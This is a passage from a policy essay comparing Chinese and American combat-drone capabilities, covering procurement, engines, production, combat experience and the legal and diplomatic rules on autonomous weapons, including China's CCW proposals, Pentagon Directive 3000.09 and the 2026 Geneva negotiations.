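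Chinese companies make bolder claims about swarms. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports that the state-owned electronics group CETC says one person can control 96 of its drones. CETC engineers said in a state media video that the drones could finish a mission together without any signal. The institute finds this somewhat more credible because China's civilian companies have announced similar advances. But those announcements also come from developers, and a test in which outsiders jammed the drones would be much more convincing.

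Scharre argues that the two countries have reached "essentially technological parity" in AI, because Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months. His evidence mostly concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These can help officers analyse intelligence and plan strikes. But a drone that has to turn within a fraction of a second needs very different software, so parity in language models is poor evidence of parity in drone software.

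### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Procurement documents show more directly what the PLA wants from AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of CSET, examines public requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes something it needs and invites companies to bid.

The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. A language model translated the documents into English and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset and consulted the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

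Several requests are relevant to combat drones. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were about sharing data within swarms of different machines, coordinating their attacks, and recognising targets by combining images from several sensors. All would be useful for crewed-uncrewed teaming, although the researchers don't link any of them to the drones in the parade.

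Many of the contracts were small, with deadlines of only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer from this that the PLA is trying many ideas quickly and expects some to fail. They also found many requests for software that helps commanders make decisions, which they think the PLA wants partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement.

The study provides little evidence about who is ahead in combat drones. The researchers left out most requests for autonomous vehicles, which they plan to analyse separately, and found none for major weapons systems. They had no access to classified documents, and a secret jet like Type B is unlikely to appear in a public call for bids. They also didn't count how many requests concerned each task. The original documents are no longer online, and the researchers don't cite individual ones, so anyone who wants to check a quotation has to contact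 the researchers.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how far the PLA has succeeded in adopting the technology, but they sounded more confident a month later. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), their article for Foreign Affairs, warns that state media may exaggerate but says that "the PLA is delivering". Its first example is that the PLA "is developing" swarms that can identify, track and attack an enemy together, which doesn't show that it has delivered any. The researchers may have had better evidence by then, since the article draws on three years of documents instead of two, but they don't describe a finished system.

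The rest of the article is more moderate. Bresnick and colleagues believe the United States still has important advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. They expect China's quick, cheap experiments to keep the gap narrow even if some fail. They think the winner will be whichever military is faster at turning prototypes into equipment its forces use in large numbers.

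They and Scharre criticise the Pentagon for its dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which the Pentagon declared a supply-chain risk. According to Scharre, Anthropic wanted limits on the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons, among other things. The Pentagon may lose some of its advantage in talent because of the dispute, but neither CCA is known to depend on Anthropic's models.

### Engines

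A jet engine produces more thrust for its size if the gas inside it is hotter. In the best fighter engines, the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades, which survive because of special alloys and tiny cooling channels. China has found such engines difficult to build. The Pentagon said in its December 2025 report that technical barriers had delayed China's advanced engine projects in the past and that it expected further progress to be "gradual", according to FlightGlobal.

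This is fair evidence that the United States is ahead in fighter engines, but that lead matters less for most drones. A subsonic wingman doesn't need a fighter engine. Anduril chose a business-jet engine for the Fury, and the FH-97A uses two engines, so each can be smaller. An air force that expects to lose a drone after a few missions can also accept an engine that wears out quickly.

Type B is the exception, because an uncrewed supersonic fighter needs a fighter's engine. China already makes engines good enough for its crewed fighters, so the engine requirement wouldn't stop it from building Type B. Depending on the engine, though, the drone could have a shorter range or need repairs more often than an American equivalent.

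### Production capacity

In Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?*, three experts disagree about the overall military balance, but two say China has the advantage in manufacturing. John Culver, a former CIA analyst, says China's lead in the size and modernity of its defence industry is probably "durable". Michael O'Hanlon, who thinks China is "not even close to parity" overall, also says it has deeper manufacturing capacity and some advantages in drone technology.

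Scharre is harsher about American industry, which he says "simply isn't good at building anything cheaply". The Pentagon's Replicator programme set out in 2023 to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds. Scharre contrasts the four million drones Ukraine makes each year with the 50,000 the US Army is buying.

These figures are for a very different product from a CCA. The Pentagon has committed a little over $1 billion to 340,000 small drones by 2027, or about $3,000 each. A CCA could cost 10,000 times as much. China's dominance in hobby drones gives it plenty of cheap motors, batteries and cameras, but these parts are little help in building a stealthy jet. Its experience of making fighters and missiles in large numbers is more relevant.

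The United States has a working production line for jet combat drones in Ohio and a published target of up to 150 aircraft a year. China has published no comparable figure. It could probably build more than the United States if it decided to, but there is no public evidence that it is building more now. Culver also warns that corruption in China's defence industry may have damaged the performance of some weapons.

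How much production matters would depend on the length of the war. If the US Air Force started with 150 CCAs and lost five a day, it would lose 150 in 30 days, while a factory making 150 a year would replace only about 12. As Aita argues, the side with more drones on the first day would have the advantage in a short war, but the larger industry would matter more as the war went on.

### Training and combat experience

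The United States clearly has more combat experience. O'Hanlon puts it ahead in air-to-air combat and complex air campaigns. In the 39-day war with Iran in early 2026, American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, according to Scharre. Chinese pilots have no comparable experience, and neither do the officers who would coordinate crewed jets, drones, tankers and missiles at the same time.

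Combat experience also helps with software. Bresnick and colleagues point out that military AI needs data that aren't on the internet, such as classified images of weapons and the signals of particular radars. The PLA has fought little and lacks much of this data. It would also have to train drone operators quickly and keep its own forces from shooting down its drones, which the war in Ukraine has shown to be difficult.

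The American lead is smaller than it looks from the number of missions. O'Hanlon acknowledges that the United States has no combat experience against an equal opponent, and neither country has fought a war with jet wingmen. Both have lost senior officers to political purges. Culver says Xi has dismissed at least 53% of China's three- and four-star officers since 2024, and O'Hanlon thinks Hegseth's firing of officers has somewhat weakened the American officer corps.

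Scharre doubts that either side can keep a long technological lead, and argues that how a military uses new equipment matters more. He cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars between 1956 and 1992, which found that the average gap in technology between opponents was less than three years. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it had put the air force in charge of naval aviation.

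Dennis Blair, a retired American admiral, does not share his pessimism about American power. Blair's essay, "The Mirage of China's Military Edge", appears alongside his in the Foreign Affairs issue *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026).

If Scharre is right about the importance of practice, the GJ-11 may be more valuable to China than the more spectacular Type B. Crews have been able to fly the GJ-11 with fighters since at least November 2025 and find out what goes wrong. The American unit in Nevada is learning similar lessons with its test aircraft, but most US fighter squadrons have not yet worked with a CCA.

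## What rules would apply to a drone that chooses its own targets?

No treaty specifically forbids a drone from choosing an aircraft and shooting it down without a person's approval. China has proposed a ban that would cover very few weapons. Pentagon policy allows such drones after a review, and the general laws of war limit what any weapon may attack.

Suppose that, during a war, an officer authorises an air-superiority drone to attack any hostile aircraft in a certain area for 20 minutes. The drone detects an aircraft, classifies it as an enemy fighter, and fires a missile that kills the pilot. Nobody looked at that aircraft before the drone fired. There is no public evidence that any of the parade drones can do this.

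### China's five conditions

In 2018, China gave its definition of autonomous weapons to a UN group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Under China's definition, a weapon is autonomous only if it is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills regardless of the target, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

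The drone in the example looks for enemy aircraft, so it doesn't kill indiscriminately and wouldn't be an autonomous weapon under the 2018 definition. A journal article quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls the definition's threshold "extremely high". Chinese delegates interviewed for the article didn't think the definition was narrow, because they expected technology to advance rapidly. That is a fair answer for the conditions about human control and learning, but a weaker one for the condition about indiscriminate killing, since better technology should make weapons more selective.

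In April 2018, China said it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that the ban should cover only their use. The same day, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). The two announcements are consistent, because a ban on use would still let China develop, build and store the weapons.

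Four years later, in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the government divided these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which countries should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It kept the five characteristics but now used them to describe the unacceptable class. This was a real change. A weapon with only some of the characteristics could now count as autonomous and need some regulation. But the proposed ban covers only weapons that have all five:

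| Characteristic | China's test | The drone in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | meets the test |
| Autonomy | no human intervention or control during the entire task | arguable, because an officer set the area and time but nobody approved the shot |
| Impossible to stop | nobody can end the operation once it has started | fails if the officer can recall it; arguable if the enemy jams the data link |
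| Indiscriminate killing | it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | fails, because it looks for enemy aircraft |
| Evolution | it learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond human expectations | fails if engineers fix its software before take-off |

Whether the drone meets the autonomy criterion depends on whether the task is the whole patrol or the attack on one aircraft. A person controlled how the patrol began, but nobody took part in the attack. The drone may not meet the evolution criterion, because an AI pilot can do all its learning in a simulator and then fly with software that no longer changes.

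The condition about indiscriminate killing would by itself exempt almost any useful air-combat drone from the proposed ban, because no air force wants a drone that shoots at its own jets. A drone that often mistook airliners for bombers would be very dangerous, but it would still be exempt because it was designed to tell them apart. A weapon that killed regardless of the target would already be illegal under the laws of war, so the ban would add little to them.

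China wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons were "not limited to" these five, and it encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. Looser criteria for those two would not remove the condition about indiscriminate killing.

The drone might not count as acceptable either. China's paper requires acceptable weapons to be under human control at all times, and a person must be able to suspend them at any moment. A drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming cuts its link fails that test, but it does not meet all five conditions for the ban. The paper has no rule for weapons that are neither acceptable nor banned, although jamming is one of the best reasons the PLA would have for letting a drone fight without human control.

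China wants each country to choose its own safeguards for acceptable weapons. It also sees no humanitarian problem with autonomy outside the "killing chain", its term for the steps from observing a target to attacking it. Flying in formation with little or no human involvement would therefore raise no humanitarian concern.

China suggested the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a model for the ban. Countries agreed to it in 1995, before such lasers were in wide use, so it is an encouraging precedent for acting early. But it prohibits only using or transferring the lasers, so a close copy would still allow countries to develop and build autonomous weapons.

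Less than three months after the parade, China's *Working paper* (2025) called the CCW the most appropriate forum for the subject and supported further discussions there. It asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs", and did not mention the five characteristics.

All of these are diplomatic proposals, which don't bind the PLA. It may have stricter rules of its own, but none are publicly known.

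### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department published its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is much broader than China's. It covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, including the drone in the example.

That doesn't make the drone illegal or even unwelcome. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The officer who chose the area and the 20 minutes exercised some judgement, and the Pentagon could decide this was enough for air combat over empty sea but too little near a busy airport.

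Senior officials would have to review such a drone before its formal development and again before it entered service. They would check, for example, whether it had passed realistic tests and would keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it couldn't stay within those limits, it would have to stop the attack or ask an operator for new instructions.

Some weapons don't need this review. One exemption covers supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The 2023 version added supervised systems that defend drones. An American wingman drone that shot down a missile aimed at another drone might therefore be exempt, while one sent to hunt enemy fighters would probably need the review. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for an urgent military need, which would be easy to claim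 during a war with China.

The 2023 text was still in force in late February 2026, when OpenAI published part of a contract with the Pentagon that cited it. It is unclear whether the department changed it later that year. The directive is a policy, not a law, so the defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

The Pentagon's directive applies only to American forces. If the drone in the example were Chinese, similar rules would protect the American pilot only if Beijing chose to adopt them.

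### The existing laws of war

The laws of war bind both countries, whatever they think of new rules. Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires forces to take every feasible step to check the target and limit harm to civilians.

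An enemy fighter jet is a lawful target during a war, even if its pilot doesn't know the drone is there. Air combat is one of the easier settings for an autonomous weapon to distinguish lawful targets from civilians, because few civilians fly over a battle and military jets differ from airliners in speed, route and shape. Identifying combatants on a city street would be far harder.

The law still poses some difficult problems in the air. The drone would have to avoid attacking an airliner that strayed into its area, a medical aircraft, or a damaged jet whose pilot was clearly trying to surrender. People make such mistakes too. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Software would not necessarily do worse with the same information.

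But the officer in the example has to make the legal judgement before knowing which aircraft will turn up. An authorisation for two minutes over an area with no air routes is easier to justify than one for 20 minutes near a busy route, because the officer can better predict what the drone will meet. The officer also has to know how often the software makes mistakes, and a few mock fights wouldn't establish that.

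Responsibility for a mistake is harder to assign when the drone chose the target. An officer who sends out a drone known to confuse airliners with bombers may have committed a crime. But if a drone fails in a way that no test predicted, perhaps nobody intended the attack or was reckless about it. Human Rights Watch has warned of such gaps in accountability, which are one reason campaigners want a new treaty.

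Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to check whether a new weapon would break international law. China is a member, and the United States, which isn't, reviews its weapons under its own policy. Neither country has to publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether China has reviewed Type A or Type B, or what it assumed about their software.

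### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Governments disagree about whether these general rules are enough. At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Russia argued that they already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most governments there thought the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

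The expert group had been preparing for that decision since 2023, when CCW members asked it to draft the elements of an agreement without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised the draft from session to session. In September 2025, two days after the parade, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

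The group finished its work in early September 2026 with a text that describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. All 128 countries in the talks accepted it, but Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). Human Rights Watch complained that the text didn't reflect all the progress made in the talks, but still considered it a good enough foundation for a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)).

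The November conference had to decide what came next. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of its committees, proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 more in 2028, ending with a draft protocol. The seven countries leading the push had wanted 25 days and a draft by the end of 2027. Both plans needed consensus, which in the CCW means a single country can block a decision.

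Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets to show they had not agreed on them. Overnight from Friday to Saturday, the "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

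Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, an organisation that funds work on such issues and wants a treaty. His account is not neutral, but it fits the other reports. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) also attributes the weaker result to Russia's opposition. The United States also wanted to avoid a binding mandate, though Russia seems to have held out longest over the wording.

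The experts now have until the end of 2028 to produce a text, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed to start treaty negotiations and repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

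China hardly appears in these accounts. In September, Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main opponents of negotiations. China gives up little by supporting the CCW and consensus while others object, and consensus would let it block a text it disliked later. That may explain its low profile, but China could also be more open to a treaty than Russia is.

A binding agreement wouldn't necessarily ban the drone in the example either. In 2022, seven European countries proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. An officer authorised this drone, so it would probably be regulated rather than banned. Regulation could still limit the area and duration of its patrol, or require it to stop attacking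 when it lost its data link.

### Votes, summits and the nuclear pledge

Most countries in the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, support new rules. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries in its disarmament committee voted for a resolution asking the CCW to move on to negotiations. Five voted against and nine abstained. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. China therefore voted in favour, abstained or didn't vote.

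The American position has hardened since December 2024, when the full UN General Assembly passed an earlier resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 and the United States was not one of the three. China abstained on the first such resolution, in December 2023. These resolutions put pressure on governments but don't bind them.

A series of summits on the responsible use of military AI has also produced only voluntary commitments, and support from the two largest military powers, the United States and China, has faded. Both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the more detailed document from Seoul in 2024, but China didn't. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

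In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The New York Times calls this non-binding pledge the only major accord between China and the United States on AI weapons. It would not apply to the drone in the example, whose missile is conventional, but it shows that the two governments can agree on human control when the danger is obvious to both and neither has to give up a weapon it wants.

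### The war game of 2020

One danger such rules address is that a fight could escalate before anyone decides it should. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND Corporation report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game about this danger. Players represented governments in an imagined East Asian crisis in which the United States and its allies faced China, and the forces relied heavily on autonomous systems.

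At one point in the game, North Korea launched a missile, and a system operated by the United States and Japan counterattacked on its own, which the players had not expected. "The speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation," the researchers wrote, as quoted by The New York Times. A human commander might have waited to see where the missile was going, or asked whether North Korea was joining the war or only sending a warning. An automatic system follows its existing instructions, even if the people who gave them had a different enemy in mind.

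To show resolve, the players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. This is risky because the other side can't see a software setting and may learn of the change only when a system fires. The researchers also suggested that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. A government shows its resolve more convincingly by risking its own people than by sending a drone.

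The game is useful because it revealed a route to escalation that sensible people had not foreseen, but it can't show how likely that route is. Other players might have chosen more cautious settings, and game designers have to decide how the imaginary machines behave. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than real leaders. The unexpected escalation began with a ballistic missile launch, so it is better evidence about automatic retaliation than about a drone in a dogfight.

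Even a small error rate could lead to wrongful attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that drones from two rival air forces meet other aircraft 40 times a day, and the software wrongly attacks in one encounter out of 10,000. That would mean 14,600 encounters a year and, on average, about one and a half wrongful attacks. The chance of at least one in a year would be about 77%.

If a person had to approve each shot and caught nine out of ten mistakes, the chance would fall to about 14%. But people under pressure tend to trust computers, so the benefit might be smaller. A person with two seconds to approve a shot may catch hardly any mistakes.

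### Does the fear of such weapons prevent war?

Palmer Luckey, who founded the combat drone maker Anduril, expects conflicts between superpowers to become rarer if countries can build weapons that deter war well enough. He would profit if governments agreed. In February 2026, he told The New York Times that Russia, China and the United States were all building AI weapons as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would perish.

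Jack Shanahan, a retired general, warned that secrecy could push countries into using untested weapons. He fears an "escalatory spiral" and wants governments to set clear limits before the technology advances beyond their control.

Deterrence has a good record among nuclear powers, which have avoided a full-scale war with one another since 1945, but the effect of 100 combat drones is much harder to predict than that of a nuclear weapon. The enemy might jam the drones, shoot them down or find a flaw in their software. A leader who doubts that the other side's drones work may not be deterred by them.

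Drones also differ from nuclear weapons in the incentive to attack first. Each nuclear power tries to keep some weapons that would survive a surprise attack, so there is less to gain from attacking first. Large numbers of drones may be most useful on the first day of a war, before the enemy has destroyed their bases, which would give both sides a reason to attack early in a crisis.

Drones could also make restraint easier. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. If a Chinese and an American drone destroyed each other over the sea, both governments might find it just as easy to stop. This argument doesn't apply to the example, where the drone has killed a pilot.

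Luckey's argument also works only if each side knows fairly accurately what the other's weapons can do, and opponents could learn little about that from the Beijing parade.

Shanahan's warning is still a prediction, though. Neither country is publicly known to have put a jet that chooses its own targets into service too early because it feared the other.
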